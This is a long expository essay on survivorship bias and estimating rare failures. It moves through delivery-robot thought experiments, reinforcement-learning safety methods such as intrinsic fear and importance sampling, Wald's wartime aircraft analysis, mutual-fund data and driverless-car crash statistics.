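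The agent can't lose more than it has, so it has limited liability, like a shareholder in a bankrupt company. The agent's owner may bear the rest of the loss. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of 500 points and one trip left, and its owner counts destruction as −10,000 points. For the robot, the direct route is worth 0.99 × 90 − 0.01 × 500 = 84.1 points, more than the safe route's 80. For the owner, it is worth −10.9, as before. Raising the penalty to a million points would not change the robot's choice, because the robot would still lose only 500.

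With many trips left, the robot would also lose its future earnings, so it has a reason to be careful. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that agents with large enough budgets choose the option with the highest expected reward. Agents with small budgets tend to be cautious when they have a lot of time left and reckless when they have little.

The main example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's patience. A moderate answer earns 10 points with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, for an average of 7. A very detailed answer earns 10 with probability 0.95 but loses 100 otherwise, for an average of 4.5. With a budget of 10 and one answer left, the assistant can lose only 10 points either way, so its average is 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one. It therefore gives the detailed answer, although the moderate one is better for the user.

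Penalties fail here for the same reason as with the robot. Rewarding an action that cannot lead to the bad outcome can work. The assistant can also ask the user for more detail, which always earns 1 point, so a bonus of more than 8 points would make asking its best choice. If every action shares some outcomes with the harmful one, Jarne Ornia and colleagues cannot guarantee that rewards based on outcomes will prevent the harm. Making the agent plan further ahead can also help but takes more computation.

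Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried a small version of the problem on five language models. Each model had $1 and could choose each round between a sure gain of $1 and a fair coin toss for $10, with the game ending if it ran out of money. With three rounds to play, tossing the coin first gives an expected final wealth of $6.88, against $6.50 for taking the sure dollar first. The three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the coin toss when told to think for as long as they needed, but took the sure dollar when told to answer quickly. The two models without extended reasoning took the sure dollar. With ten rounds to play, all five models took the sure dollar. The researchers present this as a qualitative check, and it is too small to show how often models behave this way.

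## Resets and simulation as sources of recorded failures

The delivery robot's record contains no destructions because a destroyed robot's record is lost with it. A reset avoids this loss by restarting the learner after a failure and keeping the record, so the learner can count its own destructions. This has the same effect as setting q to 1 in the formula for the frequency among survivors, p0 = pq / (1 − p + pq). Every event enters the record, whether or not it destroys the robot, so p0 equals p.

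### When a reset removes the bias

A reset removes survivorship bias if the log includes the failure, the restarted learner faces the same risk as before, and there are enough trials.

Even a simulator's log may omit failures. If the software saves a trip only once the robot has delivered its parcel, it discards every trip in which the robot is destroyed before delivery, and the log looks like the record of a robot that was never destroyed.

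The risk changes if the owner restarts the robot on a quieter street after each loss. It also changes as the robot learns. Suppose a robot is destroyed on 10% of its first 1,000 simulated trips and, after some practice, on 1% of its next 1,000. The loss rate over the whole log is 5.5%, which is far too high for the practised robot, so its current risk should be estimated from the later trips alone.

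The number of trials has to be at least on the order of 1/p. At a 1% risk, 100 trips give a 63% chance of recording at least one destruction, and 300 trips give 95%, which is the rule of three in reverse. A precise estimate takes many more. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of runs needed for a typical relative error of e:

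n = (1 − p) / (p × e²).

To estimate a 1% risk to within about 10% of its value, the robot needs 9,900 trips. A risk of one in a billion would take about 100 billion runs.

### Failures that the learner forgets

Recording every failure does not help if the learner later forgets them. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) studied this problem in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, using deep Q-networks (DQNs), neural networks that estimate the long-run reward of each action in each situation. Once disasters become rare in a DQN's training data, its estimates for dangerous situations drift as it trains on other situations, and the DQN may eventually return to the dangerous ones. A harsher penalty for disaster does not solve this, because the penalty disappears from the training data when the disasters do.

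Lipton and colleagues built a game, Adventure Seeker, to demonstrate the effect. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn the player moves 0.01 left or right, plus random noise, and earns a reward equal to the new position. A player who goes past either end falls and dies, so the player should move left when close to the top and right otherwise. A DQN quickly learned to avoid falling, but with more training it began moving right all the time. In Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, a DQN kept failing at a constant rate, although a perfect policy would never drop the pole.

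The paper's remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts the probability of disaster within a set number of moves. This network trains on two stores of past states, one for states just before a disaster and one for safe states, and each supplies half of every training batch. Because disasters are rare, the danger store can keep all the states that preceded them. The method then subtracts the predicted probability, multiplied by a constant λ, from the value the DQN is learning.

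The penalty lowers average reward only slightly if the best policy rarely comes close to disaster. Lipton and colleagues prove that the learner loses at most λε in average reward if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear network is accurate, and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in danger. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 per step.

In Adventure Seeker, every learner with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, the result depended on how early the warning came. When the fear network learned from only the last five moves before a disaster, some learners survived for millions of steps and others failed often. In the bad runs, the network predicted danger only when it was too late to keep the pole from falling, so Lipton and colleagues extended the period to 20 moves.

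They also tested the learners on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a disaster. Learners with intrinsic fear scored higher than ordinary DQNs in all three. In Seaquest, however, they lost lives about as often as the DQNs did, perhaps because they had learned that the extra points were worth the lost lives.

Showing the DQN its past failures more often did not help. The problem lies in the learner, since counting the failures in the full log would still give the right frequency.

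### Runs that end before the outcome

A log also misses a disaster if the run ends before the disaster happens. Simulated episodes usually have a time limit, and some harm builds up slowly. The gambler in the previous section with 10 points and a 51% chance of winning each toss has a 67% chance of eventual ruin. If a simulation resets after 20 tosses, only about 2% of runs end in ruin. With a limit of 100 tosses, about 26% do.

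Both figures correctly describe how often gamblers go broke within the limit. The error is treating every run that reached the limit as safe, and adding more runs of the same length does not correct it. If the risk per step is constant, an analyst can estimate it equally well from short or long runs by dividing the number of failures by the number of steps.

Human supervisors also end runs early. Suppose a supervisor watches 10,000 direct trips, of which 100 would end in the robot's destruction. The supervisor takes control 200 times, preventing 80 of the 100 losses and interrupting 120 trips that would have gone well. The log shows 20 destructions in the 9,800 trips without a takeover, or 0.2%. Counting every takeover as a destruction gives 2.2%. The true rate without a supervisor is 1%, but the log alone shows only that it is between 0.2% and 2.2%.

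Statisticians call these interrupted runs censored. The usual methods for censored data assume that the reason for stopping is unrelated to what would have happened next. That assumption fails here because the supervisor steps in when the robot seems to be in trouble. If the log simply stops at the takeover, the robot may also learn that the actions that led it into danger were harmless.

Researchers can recover the missing outcomes by rebuilding the situation in a simulator and letting the robot continue from the moment of the takeover. They already reconstruct test scenarios from driving logs, as Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies. The recovered outcomes are only as accurate as the simulation of what would have happened next.

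### Importance sampling

When failures are rare, most simulated trips reveal nothing about them. Importance sampling draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and then gives each one less weight, so that the estimate stays unbiased. Let h(x) be the natural frequency of a case x, and g(x) the frequency with which the tester draws it. If c(x) is 1 when the agent fails and 0 when it does not, the estimate from n tests is

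estimated risk = (1/n) × Σ [h(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ)] × c(xᵢ).

The crowd in the earlier example attacks on 2% of trips and destroys the robot in half of those attacks. A tester could simulate an attack on half of all trips. Each attack then has a weight of 0.02/0.5, or 0.04. In 1,000 simulated trips, about 500 have an attack and 250 end in destruction. The estimated risk of destruction per trip is 250 × 0.04 / 1,000, which is the correct 1%.

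With ordinary sampling, 1,000 trips would produce about 10 destructions, and the estimate would typically be off by 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.05 points with importance sampling. Ordinary sampling would need about 33 times as many trips to be as accurate.

The estimate is unbiased only if g(x) is above zero for every case that can occur and end in failure. Suppose the street also has an open manhole that destroys the robot on 0.2% of trips, which raises the total risk to about 1.2%. A tester whose simulations never include the manhole will still estimate 1%, however many trips they run, and the results won't show that a hazard is missing.

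Simulating such a case too rarely is almost as bad. If the tester simulates the manhole once in 100,000 trips, its weight is 0.002/0.00001, or 200. A test of 1,000 trips has a 99% chance of missing it. In the remaining 1% of tests, a single fall adds 20 percentage points to the estimate. The average over many tests is right, but nearly every individual test underestimates the risk, as happens with small samples of rare events.

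### Learning where an agent fails from its weaker versions

To use importance sampling well, a tester needs some idea of which cases are dangerous, but an agent that almost never fails provides few examples. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) got around this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* by using the agent's own training history.

The experiments used a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing from various starting poses and a simulated car that had to avoid hitting the walls of randomly generated tracks. After training for 300,000 episodes, a typical humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester choosing starting poses at random would need more episodes than the training had taken to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

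Earlier versions of the same agent had failed much more often, and Uesato and colleagues used those failures, already recorded during training, to train a network that predicts the chance of failure from a given starting condition. The network's inputs include the agent's stage of training. The method assumes that weak and strong versions of the agent fail in related ways. The predicted probabilities must rank the starting conditions well, but they don't need to be accurate.

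To search for a failure, the method draws a batch of starting conditions, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

To estimate the overall risk, the method draws a starting condition at its natural frequency and tests it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability. A condition with a predicted risk of 1% therefore has a 10% chance of being tested, and one with a predicted risk of 0.01% has a 1% chance. Rejected conditions take almost no time, because the agent never runs on them. The method then weights the failures it finds to correct for this selection. Uesato and colleagues prove that using the square root gives the least variable estimate if the predictions are exactly right.

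| Episodes needed | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure at random | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| To find a failure by guided search | 33 | 5 |
| To estimate the risk within a factor of 3, random sampling | 510,000 | 11,000 |
| To estimate the risk within a factor of 3, guided sampling | 15,000 | 750 |

For the median of five agents, guided search needed 3,100 times fewer episodes on the humanoid task and 198 times fewer in driving. The gains for risk estimation were smaller, at 34 and 14 times, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one.

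A simpler alternative was to rerun the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This usually beat random testing on the humanoid task, but it found no failures for one agent, which could by then handle all of those conditions and still failed on others. Testing an agent on known failures it has already trained on can therefore make it seem safer than it is.

Random testing was also a poor way to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in its training. By the end of random testing, 36 of them had never failed, so there was no way to rank them. The version chosen through guided testing was more than three times as reliable as one chosen from that group.

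The method fails if the final agent has a weakness that its earlier versions lacked. If the predictor rates a dangerous condition as safe, the tester will rarely draw it, and the estimate will usually be too low, as with the manhole. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random estimate whenever the random tests find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

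### From starting conditions to whole drives

Uesato and colleagues controlled only how each episode began, but later methods also change what happens during it. In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) treat the environment as an opponent that learns, step by step, how to make the agent fail. In a small grid world with moving lava, where the agent failed about 4 times in 1,000, their estimate settled after an average of 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for random testing. Corso and colleagues warn that methods designed to find a failure can keep finding one type and miss the rest, so they train several samplers and combine the results to cover more types.

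In vehicle testing, dense reinforcement learning trains the simulated traffic on the rare moments when a crash is possible and skips the uneventful driving. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites this method as an example of using learning to actively expose a vehicle's failures.

A two-part assessment from the University of Michigan, which runs the Mcity test track, shows how much this approach has advanced. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the method, and *Part II* (2026) applies it to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system.

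The researchers began with simulated traffic that imitates ordinary human driving. Recordings of real traffic contain too few crashes to show how often drivers cause them, so the researchers added human error. Each simulated driver has some chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers adjusted the error rates until the mix of crashes resembled real crash records, which supplied information about crashes that the traffic recordings lacked. The simulated drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. This match is partly a result of the tuning, so it is weak evidence that the simulation would predict crashes it was not fitted to.

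At each moment of the test, the method identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. It weights each drive by the product, over all steps, of each manoeuvre's natural probability divided by its altered probability.

Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity, with a reset after each crash or completed lap. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. In a separate test of 14 basic driving skills, it passed six. It crashed in 79% of cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. During the laps, the car also got stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle entered at a particular position. The developers fixed this fault after the researchers reported it.

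A system this unsafe crashes about once every 330 miles, so even ordinary simulation would have found its failures fairly soon. Importance sampling matters more for a car as safe as a human driver, which would crash about once every 330,000 miles. The method uses a model of human drivers to identify dangerous manoeuvres, which could become a weakness when testing such a car. It does not deliberately produce situations that a person would handle easily but the car would not, so these would occur in the simulation only about as often as in ordinary traffic.

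The researchers also bypassed Autoware's perception by giving the software the exact positions of surrounding objects instead of making it work them out from camera images and other sensor data. The estimated rate therefore leaves out any crash that would have happened because the car failed to detect something.

### What a simulator leaves out

Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated runs needed to estimate a simulator's failure rate, but it does not show whether that rate is right. A simulator contains only the hazards its builders modelled. If nobody thought of open manholes, they have zero probability in the simulator, and no sampling method will produce one.

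Fitting the simulator to real data helps only if the data include the failures. If the delivery company fitted its simulator to the surviving robots' trips, no simulated robot would ever be destroyed, however many trips the company ran. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) avoids this problem by using real crash records to guide its simulated traffic, much as Liu and colleagues do.

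The problem is especially relevant to world models, which are simulators that a neural network learns from recorded experience. *Deep SPI* (2025) points out that a world model's accuracy is certain only on average over its training data. If a new policy reaches situations the old one rarely reached, the model's predictions there may be false, and training on them can make the policy worse.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured how often robot world models predict success for actions that fail. They took successful demonstrations of simulated tabletop tasks and altered the actions partway through, for example by making the robot grip too weakly or let go too soon. They ran the altered actions to see which failed. After further training on its standard data, a world model still rated about 80% of 484 failing sequences as likely successes. When the training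 also included altered sequences with their true outcomes, the share fell to between 30% and 43%.

On a real robot arm, a model trained further on successful runs alone predicted success for 27 of 30 failing sequences across two evaluations, while models also trained on failures did so for 10. Adding 24 more successful runs to the success-only training did not help in the first evaluation, where the model still predicted success for all 15 failing sequences.

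The kind of failure also mattered. Xu and colleagues compared 140 failures from the robot's ordinary runs with 140 from altered demonstrations. The ordinary failures lowered the model's scores for good and bad actions alike, leaving an average gap of 0.014 between them, compared with 0.124 for the altered demonstrations. This is probably because each altered run shares its beginning with a success, so the model can learn which change caused the failure, although the two sets also differed in other ways. Resets let a tester create such pairs by returning to the same starting point and trying something else.

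The repair was partial, since the model wrongly rated 38% of successful sequences as failures, up from 31%. Xu and colleagues add that their models predict only a short way ahead, which hides the later consequences of a failure, as a time limit does.

Other world models also make robots look more dependable than they are. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same robot policies in seven world models and in a conventional simulator used as the reference. It looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving an object, that sharply changed a policy's success rate. On a set of two-armed tasks, 95.2% of the world models' responses understated the change. The models' estimates of how often robots failed through bad planning or bad execution were also off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average.

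Conventional simulators also reproduce reality imperfectly. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small robot car around indoor tracks and repeated the runs in a simulator. They also tried mixed reality, in which a real car drives on a real track while software inserts virtual obstacles into its sensor data. One driving system steered from camera images, and the other located obstacles with lidar, which measures distance with light. The two systems' results agreed on the easy course, where neither failed, but differed elsewhere.

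| System and course | Failures in reality | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Camera, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The differences are large, though the samples are small. To find the cause of the lidar system's failures, the researchers gave it the exact positions of the obstacles. It then completed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation, so its real-world failures had come from perception. Autoware also received exact positions in the Mcity tests, and Liu and colleagues name the realism of simulated sensor data as one of the main remaining gaps in their method.

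Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test self-driving systems, reported similar problems. They described lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour as costly or difficult to reproduce in simulation. In their review, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues note that putting real-world data into a simulator does not by itself show that its results match reality. Only 61 of the 235 studies they reviewed measured more than one aspect of the gap between simulation and reality, such as what the sensors detect and how the car behaves.

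A simulator can overstate or understate risk, so the delivery robot's owner cannot correct a simulated estimate by multiplying it by a standard factor. To check the estimate for the direct route, the owner would need real trips along it and a record of every robot that did not come back.

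## Pooled records that count the lost agents

The delivery company can also learn the risk of the direct route from real trips if it tracks every robot it sends out. Suppose it launches 1,000 robots to make up to 100 direct trips each, and the true risk of destruction is 1% per trip. About 366 robots complete all 100 trips and report no destruction. The other 634 disappear, on their 42nd trip on average.

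Pooling only the survivors' records gives 36,600 trips and no losses. Including the missing robots adds 634 losses and about 26,800 trips. The fleet has therefore lost 634 robots in about 63,400 trips, or 1% per trip, with a 95% interval of about 0.92% to 1.08%.

The record has to count both the losses and the trips of every robot. The table shows what happens when it doesn't.

| What the company counts | Losses | Trips | Estimated risk per trip |
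|---|---|---|---|
| All robots | 634 | 63,400 | 1.0% |
| Survivors only | 0 | 36,600 | 0% |
| Missing robots only | 634 | 26,800 | 2.4% |
| All losses, but only survivors' trips | 634 | 36,600 | 1.7% |
| All losses and all planned trips | 634 | 100,000 | 0.63% |
| Survivors and half of the missing robots | 317 | 50,000 | 0.63% |

If the risk is the same on every trip, the company can estimate it knowing only that 1,000 robots left and 366 finished all 100 trips. It doesn't need the missing robots' logs. The chance of surviving one trip is the hundredth root of 0.366, or about 0.99.

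The company should pool the totals rather than average the robots' individual loss rates. A robot that disappears on its second trip has a loss rate of 50% and makes no further trips that could lower it. The average of the 1,000 individual rates is about 4.4%, more than four times the true risk.

Even a complete count can mislead if the robots face different risks. In the fleet where half the routes carry a 1% risk and half a 5% risk, about 814 of 1,000 robots would be lost in 41,600 trips, a rate of 2.0% per trip. That rate is correct for the trips they made, but it understates the 3% average at launch because robots on the safer routes make more of the trips. Calculating the rate separately for each route avoids this problem.

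Separate counts also help the robots that had survived 300 trips on a risky route and could not tell it from a harmless one. If 20 robots each attempt 300 trips on a route with a 1% risk per trip, about 19 will disappear, while none will on a harmless route. A survivor that knows the count no longer has to rely on its own clean record, although it can't use the count to foresee an event that would destroy the whole fleet at once.

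### Wald's missing aircraft

A count of missing agents is useful even when nobody knows what happened to them. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980) shows how to use one. It collects eight memoranda that the statistician Abraham Wald wrote during the Second World War for the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. He wanted to estimate how likely a hit was to bring down an aircraft, using only the damage on the aircraft that returned and the number that did not.

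In his first example, 400 aircraft go on a mission and 380 return. Of these, 320 have no hits, 32 have one, 20 have two, 4 have three, 2 have four and 2 have five. Let q be the chance of surviving a hit. An aircraft survives two hits with probability q², three with probability q³, and so on. Each aircraft that returns with two hits therefore represents 1/q² aircraft that would have taken two hits if the bullets had been harmless.

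Wald assumes that enemy fire caused all 20 losses, so 80 of the 400 aircraft took at least one hit. This gives an equation with one unknown:

32/q + 20/q² + 4/q³ + 2/q⁴ + 2/q⁵ = 80.

The solution is q = 0.851, so each hit has about a 15% chance of bringing down an aircraft.

| Hits with dummy bullets | Aircraft that returned | Estimated total | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 | 320 | 0 |
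| 1 | 32 | 37.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 20 | 27.6 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Some of the losses in the lower rows came before the last hit. By Wald's method, about 12 of the 20 missing aircraft went down at their first hit and 5 at their second.

This is the inverse weighting described earlier, except that Wald doesn't need to know the survival chance in advance. He can calculate it because he knows that 400 aircraft set out. An analyst who had only the 380 returning aircraft would put 60 on the right-hand side instead of 80. The solution would then be q = 1, meaning that hits are harmless.

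The method also works for the crowd that attacks on 2% of trips and destroys the robot in half of those attacks. If 1,000 robots each make one trip, 980 return without an attack, 10 return after one and 10 go missing. Wald's equation is 10/q = 20, which gives q = 0.5 and an event chance of 20/1,000, or 2%. Separating q from the event chance requires the number of robots launched as well as the survivors' counts. If every attack were fatal, the method would fail as inverse weighting does, but the company could still estimate the risk of destruction directly from the losses.

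### What Wald had to assume

If some aircraft are lost for reasons other than enemy fire, the method overestimates the lethality of a hit. Suppose engine failure had brought down 5 of the 20 missing aircraft before they took any hits. The right-hand side of the equation would be 75, and the estimated lethality of a hit would fall from 15% to 12%.

The example also assumes that earlier hits do not weaken an aircraft. Wald later assumes only that each hit is at least as dangerous as the one before. The data then give a minimum chance of survival instead of an exact one. For two hits the minimum is 72%, almost the same as under the simpler assumption. For five hits it is 9%, compared with 45%. The minimum is so low because the first four hits might have been harmless, in which case 22 aircraft took five hits and only 2 returned.

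Wald also assumes that no aircraft took more hits than the worst-damaged survivor. He argues that if many had, some would probably have come back. This is reasonable if each hit has the same moderate lethality, but not if six hits are always fatal. We cannot tell from the survivors how common such cases are, and the same problem applies to the most severe accidents in a robot's record.

Finally, the calculation treats the observed shares as exact. In a separate example with 500 aircraft and 25 losses, Wald calculates 95% limits for q of 0.80 and 0.91. The lethality of a hit could therefore be from 9% to 20%, even if all the other assumptions hold.

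### Which hits were missing

Wald extended the method to parts of the aircraft. In another invented example, 359 of 400 aircraft return with a total of 202 hits, and the overall chance of surviving a hit is 0.85. If hits fall evenly over the aircraft, each part's share of them should match its share of the exposed area. A part with fewer hits than expected on returning aircraft must be more dangerous to hit:

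chance of surviving a hit on a part = 0.85 × (share of observed hits) / (share of area).

| Part | Share of area | Share of hits on returning aircraft | Chance that a hit is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 19.3% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 38.6% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23.1% | 26.7% | 2% |

The fuselage has the most hits, 78 of the 202, but is one of the safest places to take one. Armouring the part with the fewest hits would also be wrong. The fuel system has the fewest, 31 against 39 for the engines, but it is also the smallest part.

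The shares of area matter because damage on the returning aircraft cannot by itself show where the lost aircraft were hit. Wald imagines aircraft with two parts, where those that return have hits only on the first. Either the enemy never hits the second part or every hit there is fatal, and the returning aircraft look the same in both cases. He suggests finding the true distribution of hits from the known spread of the guns or by firing dummy bullets at an aircraft.

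In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman finds very little evidence for the dramatic parts of the popular version of this story, in which officers planned to armour the places with the most bullet holes until Wald told them to armour the engines. The surviving sources are Wald's technical memoranda and a few remarks by W. Allen Wallis, who directed the group. Nobody knows whether Wald ever drew a bullet-hole diagram like those that circulate online, and his engine figures come from hypothetical data.

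The story has some basis. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) reproduces a 1980 passage in which Wallis recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits. Casselman acknowledges this passage in a postscript. He also writes that Wald said nothing about what the military should do, but in the last of his memoranda Wald notes that such results can guide where to place armour. According to the letter accompanying the 1980 reprint, analysts later used Wald's methods on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars.

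### Records that start late or stop early

A company may know about every loss but have only part of each robot's history. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, has methods for this.

Late entry causes truncation. Suppose the company starts keeping records only after each robot's 50th trip. About 605 of the 1,000 robots are still running, and 239 of them disappear over the next 50 trips. The 605 robots together make about 23,900 trips in that time, so the estimated loss rate is the correct 1% per trip. An analyst who also counted these robots' first 50 trips would get 0.44%, because the robots that failed on those trips are not in the data.

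The correction is to count each robot only from the moment it enters the record. This assumes that robots entering late face the same risk from then on as other robots that have made the same number of trips. It also doesn't measure the risk of trips made before the record began, which would have been riskier on average in a fleet with mixed routes.

Records that stop early, called censored records, cause the opposite error if an analyst treats them as complete. *Applying Machine Learning to Life Insurance* (Chancel, Bradier and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of four people whose true average survival time is 5.775. Two of the four records stop before the person dies. Treating the end of those records as death lowers the average to 4.6, and leaving those two people out lowers it to 5.05.

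The same thing happens when analysts check forecasts before their deadlines have passed, because events that happen early already have a result and those that may still happen do not. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* examines 2,018 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, 35 of which had already happened although their deadlines were still in the future. Including those 35 raised the measured frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. Analysts can avoid this bias by using only forecasts whose deadlines have passed.

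The usual remedy for robots is to divide the losses on each trip by the number of robots still under observation. A robot whose record stops after 60 trips counts as 60 survived trips, then drops out of the calculation. This assumes that robots that drop out would have faced the same risk as those that remain.

As with the supervisor's takeovers, that assumption fails if the owner withdraws robots because they look likely to fail. Suppose 500 worn robots each face a 3% risk of loss on the next trip and 500 sound ones each face 1%, for an average of 2%. If the owner withdraws 400 of the worn robots, about 8 of the remaining 600 will be lost. That rate of 1.3% underestimates the original fleet's 2% risk.

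Inverse probability of censoring weighting corrects for this by weighting the remaining robots to also represent similar ones that were withdrawn. One in five worn robots is still running, so each of those counts as five. The 3 expected losses among them become 15, and adding the 5 among the sound robots gives 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The method assumes that the data include everything that affects both withdrawal and risk, and that some robots of each kind remain in service.

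When nobody knows why some records stopped, the company can at least calculate a range for the risk per trip. Suppose it finds the wreckage of 534 of its 634 missing robots but doesn't know why the other 100 stopped transmitting. The risk is 0.84% if none of the 100 was destroyed on its last recorded trip and 1% if all of them were.

### Mutual funds

Financial researchers have restored missing records and measured how much difference this makes. Mutual funds that do badly often close or merge with other funds, so a list of current funds leaves out many of the worst performers.

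In *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996) avoided this bias by tracking every fund that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged, they used the terms of the merger to calculate its return. Choosing the funds before knowing their fate keeps failures in the sample, as does choosing robots before launch.

Carhart (1997), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, reports that Elton and colleagues estimated the bias at between zero and 2% a year. He also cites estimates of 0.8% from Brown and Goetzmann's ten-year sample and 1.4% from Malkiel for funds that survived ten years.

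Part of the variation comes from the length of the sample. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in a later paper also titled *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, found a bias of 0.07% a year in one-year samples but 1% a year in samples longer than 15 years. They show that the bias typically grows with sample length when a fund's survival depends on several years of performance, as it seems to for American funds. A researcher comparing funds over a single year could reasonably ignore the bias, but over 15 years an extra 1% a year would make an investment look about 16% larger than it was.

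More recent data show a bias of similar size. *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?*, a study by the investment company Dimensional, measures the alpha of actively managed American stock funds from 1991 to 2020. Alpha is the part of a fund's return that its exposure to market risks does not explain. The median alpha was −0.84% a year among surviving funds and −1.44% among all funds, so leaving out the lost funds hid 0.60 percentage points of underperformance a year.

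Including the lost funds can also make managers look worse than they are. A fund may close after a run of bad luck, so its record ends before better years can offset the bad ones. This resembles the hot stove effect, and the same cause produced the 4.4% average of the robots' individual loss rates. CFA Institute (2013) summarises research that estimates this "reverse survivorship bias" at roughly 0.4% to 0.6% a year. A complete list of funds is therefore a better measure of what investors earned than of the average manager's skill.

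### Average returns and large losses

These estimates, like van Binsbergen and colleagues' for American stocks, are of average or median performance. Survivorship bias can affect estimates of large losses much more.

Suppose 98 of 100 shares gain 10% in a year, while the other two lose 50% and leave the stock exchange. The true average return is 8.8%. A database that omits the two failed shares gives an average of 10%, which is 1.2 percentage points too high. The average return on the worst 2% of shares is −50% in the full data and +10% in the database, a difference of 60 percentage points.

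Mutual funds are a mild case because a fund that closes or merges usually still has most of its investors' money. The delivery robot's owner loses far more when the robot is destroyed, so adding the missing 1% of trips back to the records made the direct route's average negative. A bias of 1% a year among mutual funds therefore doesn't show how much survivors' records understate a fatal risk.

*Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (Ranse, 2025) measures both kinds of effect among small Indian companies. It reconstructs the membership of a stock index from 2016 to 2025, using daily trading files that include companies no longer on the exchange. The index had 252 members at the end of this period, but 1,437 companies had belonged to it at some point.

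| Measure | Current members only | All past and present members |
|---|---|---|
| Average return per year | 26.17% | 21.23% |
| Largest fall from a peak | 42.3% | 48.7% |

Looking only at current members overstated the return by almost 5 percentage points a year and understated the largest fall by 6.4 points. These figures are for whole portfolios, in which gains on some shares offset losses on others, so someone who held only one or two of the failed companies could have lost far more.

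Failure probably explains only part of the gap in returns. Of the 1,185 companies that left the index, 232 stopped trading. Ranse estimates that 476 others left because they had grown too large and 477 because they had shrunk too much. A portfolio of current members also benefits from hindsight, since in 2016 it already holds companies that only later grew enough to join.

Some of the paper's other figures are less reliable. It reports an average return of −7.7% for the 232 companies that stopped trading, but this matches the average for a list of ten of them. It also puts the probability that the difference in returns is due to chance below 0.1%, although the test it describes implies about 2%.

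Restored records can still omit losses that came after a company's last trade. The worst of the ten companies on the list had lost 35% by then, but the trading files cannot show how much its shareholders lost afterwards. Ranse cites a 1997 study by Shumway, which found that missing returns of this kind led to a substantial overstatement of returns on small American companies. Leaving an exchange does not always mean failure, however, since four of the ten had gained between 6% and 13% by the time they stopped trading.

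## Where pooling across a fleet fails

Counting every lost robot gives the delivery company the right average for the trips in its record. But that average may not apply to the company's next trip, and the record may be too short to measure rarer kinds of loss. Driverless cars are a good test of both problems because the operator Waymo publishes its fleet's mileage and crashes.

### Enough miles for injuries, but not for deaths

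Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. This figure comes from applying the rule of three to the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles.

That figure is a minimum, because a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of getting that far without a death. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. Proving a 20% improvement would take 11 billion miles, and the test would still miss a real improvement of that size one time in five.

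By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, which is plenty to measure how often its cars are in crashes that injure people. Waymo calculates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 1,020 such crashes. Its cars had about 180, or 82% fewer. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the numbers are about 58 for human drivers and 3 for Waymo.

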